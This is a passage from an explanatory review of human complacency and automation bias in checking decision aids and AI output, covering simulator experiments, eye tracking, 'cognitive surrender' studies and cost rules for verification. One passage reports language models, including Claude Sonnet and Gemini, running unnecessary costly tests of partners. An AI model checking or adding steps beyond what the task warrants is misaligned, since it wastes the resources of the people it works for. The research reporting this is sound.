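Their clicks had given little sign of trouble. On average, they completed 93.5 percent of the necessary steps, and this figure stayed about the same throughout the two hours. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues regard as a sensible economy. (Bahner and colleagues' figure of 60 percent may not be comparable, because they counted all the relevant readings.)

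Checking was less complete when it required more work. Students completed 98 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91 percent for the most complex. For the complex faults, students with the most automated aid completed fewer steps than the other aided groups. They usually opened the readings but skipped the adjustments. Their aid carried out all the repairs, so they never had to operate the controls after accepting a diagnosis, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that the habit of not using the controls spread to their checking. These students also accepted diagnoses faster, after an average of 21 seconds compared with about 28 in the other two groups.

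By contrast, an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues with much the same simulation found that users of the most automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses than users of a less automated one. But the most automated aid waited for a fixed period and then acted unless the user vetoed it, so users could not finish sooner by agreeing quickly. Manzey and colleagues point out that the comparison is hard to interpret because the groups were under different time pressure and the users improved a great deal with practice. Still, the result suggests that people with a highly automated aid may check less partly because agreeing is the fastest way to finish, which a designer can change.

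Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it, so incomplete checking accounts for only the other 7.

The time students spent on each reading helps explain how this could happen. While the aid's diagnoses were correct, the students who would later reject its wrong diagnosis and those who would follow it spent about the same time per reading. When the readings contradicted the aid, the students who rejected its diagnosis spent longer on each one, as one would expect if they had seen something odd. Those who followed it spent no longer than before.

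Manzey and colleagues inferred that many of the students who followed the aid had looked at the contradictory readings without really processing them. They compared this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. The students had trained for hours and the readings unmistakably contradicted the diagnosis, so they were unlikely to have misunderstood them. A student who had noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid would probably have hesitated. Similarly, Schriver and colleagues had reported that expert pilots paid more attention to the signs of a failure when there was one, and that those who paid more attention made more accurate decisions.

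The timing evidence is suggestive, but Manzey and colleagues did not consider it conclusive. People who notice a contradiction will look at it for longer, so the extra time may be a result of noticing it rather than the cause. The other students might still have missed the problem if they had looked for longer. A student who noticed the contradiction but dismissed it immediately would not stand out in the timings.

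### Three routes to a commission error

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 engineering students and the most automated aid, to find out what users had taken in. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The student then had to state what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings compared with each other. The researchers had told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, but no session lasted more than four, so the students could not anticipate the end.

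Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. The click log recorded whether they had opened all the necessary readings, and their answers showed whether they knew what those readings were. Together, these measures distinguish three ways of making the error.

| Route to the error | Opened all the necessary readings? | Could report the contradiction? | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | No | Not relevant | 6 |
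| Looking without taking in | Yes | No | 4 |
| Discounting contrary evidence | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Three of the four students who looked at the evidence without taking it in said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied. It had been much lower. The fourth had opened two readings but could not say how they compared. The one student who discounted the evidence reported all of it correctly but could not give a clear reason for siding with the aid.

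Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings, so the questions were not too hard for an attentive user. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference in attention, though, because people remember a contradiction more easily once they have noticed it.

A recall test also cannot show when the information was lost. The three students who reported a normal flow may have misread the display because they expected it to agree with the aid. Alternatively, they may have read it correctly, accepted the diagnosis for some other reason, and then worked out from the diagnosis what the flow must have been. The questions came immediately, which makes forgetting less likely but does not exclude it. (Pilots in a simulator have also remembered confirming signals that never appeared, as a later section describes.)

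Eleven errors are too few to show how common each route to error is. But across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed, so a supervisor auditing the click logs would have found nothing wrong with their checking.

Discounting may have been rare because of the task. Each fault had definite symptoms, so a user who took in the readings had little room to interpret them in the aid's favour. A shadow on a mammogram is much more ambiguous, so discounting could well be more common among radiologists. Discounting is also harder to explain in terms of attention, and Manzey and colleagues claim only that the integrated model covers most kinds of automation bias.

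Overall error rates also depend on the circumstances. In the Berlin group's experiments, the share of users who followed an aid's first wrong diagnosis in the test ranged from about 20 to 75 percent, although the task was nearly the same each time.

### Evidence for the feedback loops

The second experiment also tested the feedback loops. Half the students encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Within each half, some students received 5 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and others received 20.

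An early failure by the aid made students less likely to follow its wrong diagnosis at the end. Of the 44 students who had encountered an early failure, 2 did so, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. In the longer sessions, students with an early failure completed 97 percent of the necessary steps when the aid was right, compared with 92 percent for the others, and this difference lasted for the full two hours.

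The students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and then recovered slowly. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. But the students' checking stayed at its higher level while their trust recovered, so anyone who relied on a trust questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the failure no longer affected their checking as much.

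There was much less evidence of learned carelessness. Students who had encountered no failure trusted the aid more over the first three blocks, but their checking did not decline significantly. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors either. Five of 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones, and 6 of 44 did so after only 5. Manzey and colleagues conclude that both loops influenced verification. Their figures support this for the corrective loop, but for learned carelessness they show a change in trust and not in behaviour. Checking declined most clearly in the first experiment, when students gradually stopped opening the inessential readings, which did not harm their diagnoses.

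Two hours may be too short for carelessness to develop, particularly among students whom the researchers had just warned to check everything. Some of the decline may also have occurred during the practice trials, in which the aid was always right. But monitoring in the 1993 experiment deteriorated after about 20 minutes. A likely reason for the difference is that the life-support system turns on a warning light whenever there is a diagnosis to verify, so the user does not have to remember to check. The engine gauges in the 1993 experiment gave no such prompt when the automated monitor missed a malfunction. If so, learned carelessness should develop faster in monitoring than in verification, but an experiment would have to measure both over the same period to confirm this.

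### Eye movements

Most real instruments are always visible, so users leave no record of clicks, but researchers can track their eyes instead. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of a future system in which controllers and pilots would share decisions. An aid helped the controllers detect conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The aid improved their performance and reduced their mental workload when it was reliable, but when it was unreliable they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than controllers working without it.

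Eye movements help explain this result. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than without it. This matches their model's prediction that people withdraw attention from the raw information, and that this matters when the aid fails. The evidence is also valuable because the participants were qualified professionals doing a version of their own job.

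A later study, *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), tested 96 people who monitored three automated displays at once. The displays were right 70, 85 and 95 percent of the time. Participants divided their gaze about equally among them, although someone trying to catch as many failures as possible would look most at the least reliable display, other things being equal. Their success in detecting failures hardly varied with reliability, but they did worse when the workload was high.

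This seems to conflict with Bailey and Scerbo's finding that people monitor automation less well as it becomes more reliable. The participants may have formed one opinion of the automation as a whole or been too busy to keep track of which display was which. Users in Bahner and colleagues' experiment did distinguish between an aid's alarms and its diagnoses. But those are different functions, whereas the three displays differed only in how often they were wrong.

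In the same study, participants failed to detect the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws the user's attention to where the error is. When the automation misses a problem, nothing draws attention to the display, so the user has to be looking already to notice it.

However, people sometimes look at a display and still miss what it shows. In 1997, Duley and colleagues superimposed an automated monitoring display on the display for a manual task, so that participants could see both without looking away from either. Participants still missed some of the automation's failures, which the position of the display cannot explain. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens later found a similar problem in a flight simulator, where pilots looked at the indicator showing their flight management system's mode and still made errors about the mode.

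Gaze is therefore an imperfect measure of attention. A person can look straight at a gauge while thinking about something else, as the pilots may have done. People can also notice a flashing light or a needle far out of place from the corner of an eye. An experienced controller may learn as much from one look at the radar as a beginner learns from three, so comparing the same person with and without the aid is more informative than comparing different people.

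Researchers also cannot tell from eye movements why a person looks where they do. A controller who decides to leave conflicts to the aid and concentrate on other work may look at the radar as often as one whose attention has drifted without their realising it.

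## Is complacent use unintentional?

Some people stop checking an aid without noticing, while others decide to stop, and most experiments cannot distinguish between the two. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because a reminder may be enough for someone who hasn't noticed a lapse, but someone who has decided that checking isn't worth the time needs a reason to change their mind. Researchers disagree about whether complacency is intentional. Yetgin and colleagues describe complacent users as mindless, while *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) defines complacency toward AI as intentional neglect.

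### Intention in models of technology use

Researchers studying why people adopt computer systems have mostly assumed that people use a system because they intend to. In Fred Davis's 1989 technology acceptance model, people who expect a system to be useful and easy to use form an intention to use it, and the intention leads to use. Intention is also central to later models of "continuance", or why people keep using a system. Many researchers have even measured intention as a substitute for use.

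*How Habit Limits the Predictive Power of Intention* argues that the assumption that intention determines use is plausible when people first adopt a system but less so later, because frequent actions become automatic. Moez Limayem and colleagues tested this idea on undergraduates' use of the web. According to Reliable Plant's *Habit plays major role in continued use of technology tools*, they found that habit becomes prevalent with regular use and changes how far people's intentions predict what they do. The article gives the example of someone who opens a browser and visits the same few sites at the start of every working day.

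These models are about whether people use a system at all, but a person can use an aid on purpose and neglect to check it by accident. For example, a driver who means to follow a satnav's directions does not usually mean to miss a "road closed" sign. Evidence that people intend to use an aid therefore does little to show whether they intend to leave it unchecked.

Complacent use may begin as a choice and become a habit. A doctor might think carefully the first time she accepts an aid's reading of a scan without verifying it, but not think about it at all by the five-hundredth. Those who consider complacent use intentional and those who consider it unintentional could then both be right about the same doctor at different times.

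### Automatic acceptance

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, automatic thinking, often called System 1, from slow, deliberate thinking, called System 2. Deliberate thinking can correct an automatic response, but it takes effort and people often don't start it. On this account, a recommendation seems right and the user accepts it before starting to weigh the evidence. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) uses dual-process theory to explain why people still rely too much on AI systems that give reasons for their recommendations. Those reasons can expose an error only if the user thinks them through.

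Yetgin and colleagues applied dual-process theory to decision aids. Participants completed five trials of a complex decision task with an aid, and the researchers varied the accuracy of its recommendations. They compared what participants said about their use of the aid with eye-tracking records of where participants looked. From this comparison, they concluded that using the aid and continuing to use it were less intentional than theories of technology use assume. They also found that users could be complacent even about recommendations they knew were inaccurate.

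This last finding fits poorly with the aviation reporting system's definition of complacency, which requires an unjustified assumption that all is well. Automatic acceptance would explain the finding, because knowing about the aid's errors doesn't affect someone who fails to recall them when accepting a recommendation. But a participant could also accept a poor recommendation knowingly, because working out a better answer is tedious and little depends on it. Five trials are hardly enough to form a habit, so if acceptance was automatic, long practice with the aid did not cause it.

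Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add AI to dual-process theory as System 3. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a user adopts an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides their own intuition and deliberation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from the broader practice of cognitive offloading, in which a tool can support a person's judgement without replacing it. For example, a person is offloading when they use a calculator for the arithmetic on a tax return, but surrendering if they let a chatbot decide what they owe and barely read its answer.

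Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that invite a quick but wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers controlled whether its answers were right. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw said that participants consulted the AI more than half the time, and that those who did so adopted its wrong answers more than 80 percent of the time.

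Participants didn't have to consult the AI, so doing so was intentional, but the adoption rate doesn't show whether they also chose to accept its answers unchecked. Consulting the AI made them more confident, even when they went on to give a wrong answer. This would be odd if they knew they were taking a risk, so they may have thought the AI was better at puzzles than they were.

### Four ways to approve the same error

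Suppose a housing office uses a language model to summarise tenants' letters, and requires its clerks to compare each summary with the letter before filing it. One summary leaves out the tenant's complaint that the heating has failed. A clerk might approve it for any of these reasons:

- The clerk hasn't noticed that their checking has lapsed. They open every letter and would say that they read it, but for weeks they have only glanced at the first few lines.
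- The clerk half-knowingly puts the check off. They file the summary meaning to read the letter after lunch, with a vague sense that they said the same yesterday.
- The clerk chooses not to check. The summaries are nearly always right, the queue is long, and they have decided to approve them unread.
- The clerk believes that the model knows better. They may skip the letter for this reason, or read it, see the complaint, and assume that the model had good grounds for leaving it out.

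The tenant goes without heating in every case. A clerk who decides to approve summaries unread relies on the model deliberately. Whether this is sensible depends on how much effort checking takes and how much harm errors do. A clerk who puts off checking is the hardest to classify, because they feel uneasy but never decide whether to check.

People who believe that the model knows better can still check its output to any degree, or not at all. Banker and Khetani (2019), in *Algorithm Overdependence*, found evidence of this deference among shoppers. In one of their five experiments, 143 people chose among five pairs of headphones at the same price. A system presented as using their preferences recommended either a good pair or one that was identical except for worse sound and noise cancellation. Thirty-two percent of participants chose the worse pair when the system recommended it, compared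 with 3 percent when the system recommended the better pair.

Half the participants had examined all five pairs and made a choice before seeing the recommendation, but this did not significantly protect them from inferior recommendations. Of those who had chosen first, 38 percent changed their minds after an inferior recommendation, compared with 14 percent after a good one. Inattention is a poor explanation, because these participants had just studied the options. In another experiment, participants were about equally likely to choose an inferior phone charger whether the researchers listed two features for each charger or nine, so the effort of comparing products does not explain the deference either.

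Banker and Khetani attribute the choices to a belief that the algorithm has greater expertise than the user. In their most direct test, participants chose a treatment for an imaginary muscle injury. Among people with no practice in comparing the treatments, 21 percent chose an inferior one when the system recommending it was described as well developed, compared with 4 percent when it was described as new and experimental. Participants who had practised first showed no such difference. However, only 61 people had no practice, so the two percentages together represent about eight people. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that people followed bad recommendations.

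People who followed the inferior recommendations were also less confident in their choices than those who didn't, which fits the idea that they deferred because they doubted their own judgement. But in Shaw and Nave's experiments, AI advice raised people's confidence. The difference may be that shoppers were still unsure which headphones would suit them, while each puzzle had a single answer and the AI supplied one.

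### Complacency as intentional neglect

Le and Kunz define AI complacency as an employee's tendency to "intentionally neglect" validating AI-generated content, even when it contains errors. They later call it a "conscious (or semi-conscious)" decision to give supervision a low priority, which would include the clerk who puts off reading the letter. They distinguish it from overreliance, in which users defer to an AI system because they believe it has superior expertise.

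Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants in total. Participants played an employee, read some background facts and then reviewed AI-generated material that contradicted or omitted some of them. The experiments varied how accountable participants were for monitoring the AI. In the first experiment, for example, the high-accountability group read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, submit it to a manager and justify their decisions. The low-accountability group read that they were responsible only for basic verification and that the material could go to the client without a manager's review.

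Participants also rated how accountable they felt and answered questions that measured complacency. The third column of the table gives the change in the complacency score for each one-point drop in felt accountability, and the fourth gives the change in the final outcome for each one-point rise in complacency.

| Study | Error in the AI's output | Lower accountability and complacency | Complacency and outcome | Outcome |
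|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Two of four social media posts misstated a shop's opening hours or delivery terms | +0.30 | Odds of accepting × 1.75 and × 1.6 | Decision to accept or reject |
| 1B | A report invented praise for a brand's colour options | +0.20 | Odds of accepting × 1.7 | Decision to accept or reject |
| 2 | An email extended an online-only car offer to the showroom | +0.29 | Odds of accepting × 1.4 | Decision to accept or reject |
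| 3 | A refund request omitted a missing charger | +0.16 | −0.14 | Rated willingness to oversee the AI |
| 4 | A clinic's schedule left out a doctor's break | +0.14 | −0.11 | Rated willingness to oversee the AI |
| 5 | A letter blamed a faulty television on the customer's power supply | +0.31 | +0.20, not significant | Rated tendency to make commission errors |

Only the first three studies measured behaviour as an outcome, and that behaviour was a choice in a role-played task. If a participant had an even chance of accepting a false post, multiplying the odds by 1.75 would raise the chance to 64 percent, a sizeable difference. In Study 1A, complacency had no significant relation to accepting correct posts, so it did not simply measure a tendency to say yes. The 160 participants in Study 1B worked in retail, and their years of experience made no significant difference to complacency.

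Felt accountability modestly predicted complacency in these three studies. Models that included it explained 6 to 15 percent of the variation in complacency scores. The models also appear to use participants' ratings of how accountable they felt instead of their randomly assigned groups. This loses much of the benefit of an experiment, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever their instructions. Felt accountability had no significant direct relation to accepting the false material once complacency was taken into account.

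In the last three studies, the results depended on the details of the scenario. In Study 3, lower accountability was clearly related to complacency only when participants read both a complicated procedure and a description of other urgent work. They did not have to do that other work, so the study didn't test divided attention as the 1993 flight simulation had. In Study 4, complacency predicted less willingness to oversee the AI only among participants who had read that their work was closely tied to a team's.

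Study 2 was supposed to separate complacency from overreliance, so it measured both. Lower accountability was related to complacency but not significantly to overreliance (a coefficient of 0.05). Le and Kunz then estimated how far low accountability led to acceptance of the false email by way of each. The estimate was 0.10 for complacency, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.23, and 0.01 for overreliance, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.05. (These figures are on a logarithmic scale of odds.)

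Only one of the two routes was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that they differ. The interval for the difference between them ran from −0.003 to 0.21, which just includes zero. In the three later studies, people who scored higher on overreliance also scored higher on complacency. The distinction between overreliance and complacency makes sense in theory, since a clerk who trusts the model's judgement differs from one who is merely busy, but these questionnaires separate the two only weakly.

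The studies also provide little support for the word "intentionally". Le and Kunz treat accepting false material without thorough verification as a sign that the person deliberately skipped checking, but a decision to accept doesn't show whether the person checked. A participant who approved the post with the wrong opening hours may have compared it with the brief and misremembered the hours. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study, most people who missed an error had tried to find one.

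Another difficulty is that the low-accountability group had read in their instructions that only basic verification was their job, so a participant who checked lightly may have been doing what the employer asked. That would be intentional, but it would hardly be neglect, and by the employer's standard it may not be complacency either.

### What different kinds of evidence reveal about intention

Self-reports are the most direct evidence of deliberate reliance. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of an AI system for reviewing scientific literature. After using the system briefly, 22 of 63 participants said they would accept its summaries and reports without additional checking. Such reliance would presumably be a conscious choice, but the participants were predicting their behavior and might act differently when writing a real review.

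The other 41 are harder to interpret, because someone who sincerely intends to check may still stop checking. Respondents to a questionnaire can't report a lapse they haven't noticed. Those who know they failed to check may give a reason they thought of afterwards, so "I was too busy" could describe a choice or be an attempt to make sense of a lapse.

Eye movements can show whether a person looked at the evidence, but not why they stopped looking. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* describes an experiment in which participants guided a convoy of three vehicles with advice from a route-planning agent. The researchers used eye movements to help distinguish cases where participants wrongly accepted the advice out of complacency from cases where they processed the information incorrectly. As the Berlin experiments showed, a person can also look at the evidence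 without taking it in.

Combining eye tracking with self-report, as Yetgin and colleagues did, is more informative than using either alone. If a clerk says they read every letter and the eye tracker shows that they didn't, they are either unaware of the lapse or unwilling to admit it. But a mismatch is weaker evidence of automatic behaviour than it may seem. A question about intention concerns what a person plans to do, while an eye tracker records where they look, so the two could disagree even if both were accurate.

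In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the rate at which people rejected faulty AI advice rose from 20 to 42 percent with the bonus and feedback. Many participants who would otherwise have accepted the AI's errors were evidently able to reject them when they had more reason to check.

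The experiment introduced a bonus and feedback together, so it doesn't show that their acceptance had been deliberate. The money would give people a reason to reconsider if they had chosen not to check. Feedback would alert those who had unintentionally failed to check, and would show those who thought the AI knew better that it was often wrong. A group with the bonus but no feedback would have been a better test of whether the acceptance was deliberate. Those who still followed the faulty advice weren't necessarily acting automatically, since some may have been unable to solve the puzzles and others may not have thought 20 cents worth the trouble.

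The effect of effort is also hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction required extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The effect of effort could reflect a choice, but people often take the easier course without deciding to. Because the extra effort was in making the correction, some participants may have noticed an error and left it alone, which would not be a failure of checking.

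A person's surprise at an error is informative only if it is clear what surprised them. Le and Kunz mention two lawyers whom a judge fined for submitting court citations that ChatGPT had invented. A lawyer in that position might be astonished that the cases don't exist. This would show that they had trusted the system, but not whether they had decided against looking the cases up, since someone who deliberately accepts a small risk of error can also be surprised when one occurs. Surprise at one's own conduct ("I was sure I had checked that") is better evidence of an unnoticed lapse, although a person facing a fine has an obvious motive to express it.

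An experimenter could test whether complacent use is unintentional before anyone discovers an error. In a simulation that logs which readings users open, like the one in Berlin, the experimenter could ask users how many of the last 20 recommendations they had verified and reward accurate estimates. People whose checking had lapsed without their noticing should overestimate, while those who had decided not to check should be about right. Asking users separately whether they consider the aid a better judge than themselves would help identify those who defer to the aid's expertise.

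## When is it reasonable to check less?

It is reasonable to check an aid less when the time and effort of checking outweigh the expected benefit. A person with other work to do should check a reliable aid only occasionally, and will therefore miss some of its failures without being at fault. To show that this person was complacent, a researcher has to work out how much checking was worthwhile, and researchers have not attempted this in most experiments.

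### Moray and Inagaki's objection

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the user looked at the aid less often than an ideal user would have. Moray returned to the issue in 2003.

Suppose a display shows each fault for 10 seconds, and the user's other work is so important that the best policy is to look once every 30 seconds. If faults begin at random moments, the user will see about a third of them. An investigator who counted the missed faults might well blame the user, who could not have caught more without neglecting more important work.

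Moray and Inagaki distinguished three kinds of user. A complacent user checks less often than is optimal, a well-calibrated user (Moray's word is "eutactic") checks at the optimal rate, and a sceptical user checks more often. A sceptical user catches more of the aid's failures than a well-calibrated one, but their other work suffers.

On this view, the 1993 flight simulation does not establish complacency. Participants whose automated monitor had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than participants whose monitor had varying reliability. The constant-reliability group may have been complacent while the other group was well calibrated, or it may have been well calibrated while the other group was too sceptical. Because the monitors failed equally often on average, it is unlikely that both groups checked the optimal amount, but detection rates cannot show which group was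 further from it.

### How often to look at a display

Moray and Inagaki proposed the sampling theorem, from communications engineering, as a standard for how often to check. If a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second, 2W evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct it. The psychologist John Senders had already applied the theorem to people watching gauges. If a needle never completes a swing in less than 20 seconds, a person who looks every 10 seconds can follow it. By this standard, someone who looks every 30 seconds is complacent and someone who looks every two seconds is sceptical.

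The theorem is hard to apply to an aid that fails. It applies to signals that vary smoothly, but a sensor usually breaks all at once, and a signal that jumps has no highest frequency. The theorem also ignores the consequences of missing a change, so it gives the same rate for a reactor's pressure gauge and a fridge thermometer if both vary equally fast. With enough gauges, a user couldn't physically look as often as it requires. People also don't look at fixed intervals, as the theorem prescribes, but sensibly return sooner to a needle that is moving quickly or is close to its limit. A single diagnosis doesn't fluctuate, so the theorem doesn't apply to verifying one.

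Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed the SEEV model (salience, effort, expectancy, value), which includes some of what the theorem leaves out. In its simplest form, the chance that a person looks at a display rises with how conspicuous it is, how often they expect it to show something new and how much that information matters, and falls with the effort of looking. Wickens holds that expectancy and value should guide attention, and that salience and effort often distort it.

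A reliable aid lowers expectancy because the user learns that the raw data rarely contradict it. A pilot who looks at a gauge less often for this reason may be well calibrated, but one who does so because a new screen has pushed the gauge out of easy view is responding to effort and may be neglecting something important. However, researchers have to choose the weights of SEEV's four terms or estimate them from behaviour, so the model is more useful for describing where people look than for deciding how often they should look.

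Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to calculate the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and looked for the lowest. In their model, the best policy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, participants whose automation was constant and highly reliable incurred a higher monitoring penalty than the others, so they fell short of the standard. But they became more efficient over time. If complacency had caused their poor monitoring, they should have moved away from the optimum as they got used to the automation.

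### A cost rule for verification

It is easier to set a standard for a single recommendation. A check is worth making when

(1 − r) × d × L > c

Here r is the aid's reliability, d is the chance that a check catches an error if there is one, L is the loss from an uncaught error and c is the cost of checking. The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents.

Suppose the housing clerk who compares summaries with tenants' letters spends £5 worth of time reading each letter and notices nine errors in ten, and each uncaught error costs £500. If 98 percent of the summaries are right, reading a letter prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × £500 = £9, so the clerk should read it. If 99.5 percent are right, reading prevents an average loss of only £2.25, so the clerk should file the summary without checking it. Checking breaks even when about 98.9 percent of the summaries are right.

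A thousand summaries at 99.5 percent reliability will contain about five errors. If the clerk reads none of the letters, these errors cost £2,500. Reading every letter costs £5,000 and still misses half an error on average, which brings the total to £5,250. Not reading the letters is therefore the cheaper policy, even though an auditor would find about five bad summaries in the files.

The rule also gives people less reason to check if they are bad at it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers found 39 percent of the hidden errors. If the clerk found the same share, checking an aid that is 98 percent reliable would be worth £3.90 per check, less than it costs. In that case, improving the checks would be more useful than demanding more of them.

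Users are also likely to miss errors that resemble their own. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes a study of 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image and then saw an AI system's estimate. They gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates that agreed with their own initial mistakes. An expert's average rate of catching errors may therefore overstate d for errors the expert and the aid share.

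The rule doesn't account for checks that do harm. Suppose that, in one case in a hundred, the clerk misreads a letter and "corrects" a summary that was right, and that this mistake also costs £500. At 98 percent reliability, this reduces the value of a check by 0.98 × 0.01 × 500 = £4.90, from £9 to £4.10, which is less than the check costs.

Reliability also varies from case to case. A model that is right 99.5 percent of the time overall might be right only 95 percent of the time about handwritten letters, and checking one of those would be worth £22.50. A clerk who checks only the handwritten letters could verify very few summaries and still be well calibrated, so the share of recommendations a person checks is a poor measure of whether they check enough.

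### Learning that an aid is reliable

New users have to estimate the aid's reliability from experience. Suppose a clerk initially considers every error rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely (a uniform prior). After the clerk has confirmed that n summaries are all correct, the expected error rate is 1/(n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession.

At first the expected error rate is one half, and a check is worth £225. After 8 confirmed successes the expected rate is one in ten, and a check is worth £45. After 43 a check is worth £10, after 88 it is worth exactly the £5 it costs, and after 89 it is worth less than it costs. The value of checking has fallen only because of the clerk's experience with the summaries, not because the clerk has become lazy or bored or the summaries have improved.

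If a clerk has found one error in n summaries, the expected error rate rises to 2/(n + 2), so checking is worthwhile until n reaches 178. A sensible learner would therefore check for much longer after seeing the aid fail, as the Berlin students did after an early wrong diagnosis.

The stopping point also depends heavily on the stakes. If an uncaught error cost £5 million instead of £500, checking would be worthwhile until the system had succeeded about 900,000 times. No one could check that many cases, so someone who stops checking a dangerous system after years of good performance is relying on something other than its record.

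A clerk who learns in this way can still stop checking too soon. A check that misses one error in ten does not prove that a summary was correct, so some of the 89 apparent successes may be errors. Allowing for this raises the break-even point from 88 clean checks to about 98. Bad luck is a bigger problem than missed errors. An aid that is right 98 percent of the time is worth checking, but it has about a 17 percent chance of making no errors in its first 89 cases, after which the clerk would stop.

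Once the clerk stops checking, nothing in their own work will correct the mistake. They also won't find out if the aid gets worse, for example because the supplier updates the model or tenants start writing about a new benefit. The cost rule counts only the error that a check might catch today, but a check also helps the clerk decide whether to check tomorrow. That can justify some checks that the rule would reject.

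Light checking provides this information slowly. Suppose the clerk reads one letter in 20, chosen at random, and the error rate rises to 5 percent. On average, the clerk will catch the first error after about 444 summaries, about 22 of them wrong. Whether this is good enough depends on how likely the aid is to get worse, which the clerk usually cannot know.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) describes 74 scenarios in which a language model works with imperfect partners and can pay to test one of them first. The researchers calculated the cheapest policy for each scenario. Testing was best in 42 and skipping the test in 32, so even a user who fully considers what could be learned from a test should often skip it. Six of the models tended to test when they should not have, including Claude Sonnet in 29 of the 32 scenarios and Gemini in 26. Nearly all the unnecessary tests were of the partner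 that was certain to stay unchanged. What a model learned about this partner would remain true, but the test cost more than that information was worth.

In Moray and Inagaki's terms, these models were sceptical. The experiment provides little evidence about people, who get tired and bored, but it shows that a researcher can measure excessive checking as easily as complacency once there is a standard. The extra cost of checking can also be small. In one scenario, six of the seven models ran an unnecessary test, which raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. One of them, Gemini, made the right decisions after seeing its partner succeed, so its later choices alone would not have revealed the error.

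### Whether the life-support experiments answer the objection

The Berlin group's experiments with a simulated life-support system seem to meet Moray and Inagaki's demand, because they compared users' checking with a standard set in advance. Manzey and colleagues even described their standard as a model of "eutactic" sampling. The argument is that users who checked less than this were not responding rationally to a reliable aid.

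The standard was complete verification, which is right for someone who must never accept a wrong diagnosis but is not necessarily the most efficient policy.

As a rough calculation, suppose a full check took a student 15 seconds and ordering the wrong repair meant two extra minutes of work. In the first of the two 2012 experiments, the aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses, so a perfect check would have saved about six seconds on average. The students received 70 euros for completing the study, and a student who cared only about saving time should have checked nothing. They completed 93.5 percent of the necessary steps. This made them sceptical if judged by time saved, but they fell slightly short of their instructions, which explicitly told them to check each diagnosis. For a real spacecraft crew, the danger would easily justify the time needed for a full check.

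The pattern of their checking is also consistent with skipping steps to save effort. They completed 97.6 percent of the steps for the simplest faults, 93.1 percent for those of medium complexity and 91.1 percent for the most complex. If they had forgotten steps at random, the percentage would have been about the same for every kind of fault. However, a longer procedure may also be harder to remember, so this does not prove that they were trying to save effort.

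The experiments' evidence against a purely rational explanation comes from the students who opened all the necessary readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Weighing the effort of checking against its benefit can explain why someone does not look, but these students had already made the effort and gained nothing from it. Some may have been clicking to satisfy their instructions without meaning to use what they saw. Even so, once a reading is on the screen, comparing it with the diagnosis takes very little extra effort, so inattention is a more plausible explanation than a decision to save effort.

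### Experiments on the cost of checking

Checking can take much of a user's time. A study cited in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* found that programmers spent an average of 22.4 percent of their sessions thinking about and verifying suggestions from the coding assistant Copilot. The estimate is based on how the programmers labelled their own sessions afterwards. In biology, checking may mean going back to the original tissue images, which can take far longer than reading the AI system's summary.

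If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, making checks easier or more valuable should reduce the number of errors they accept. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI system suggested one. The system was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone. The researchers measured how often participants accepted its wrong suggestions.

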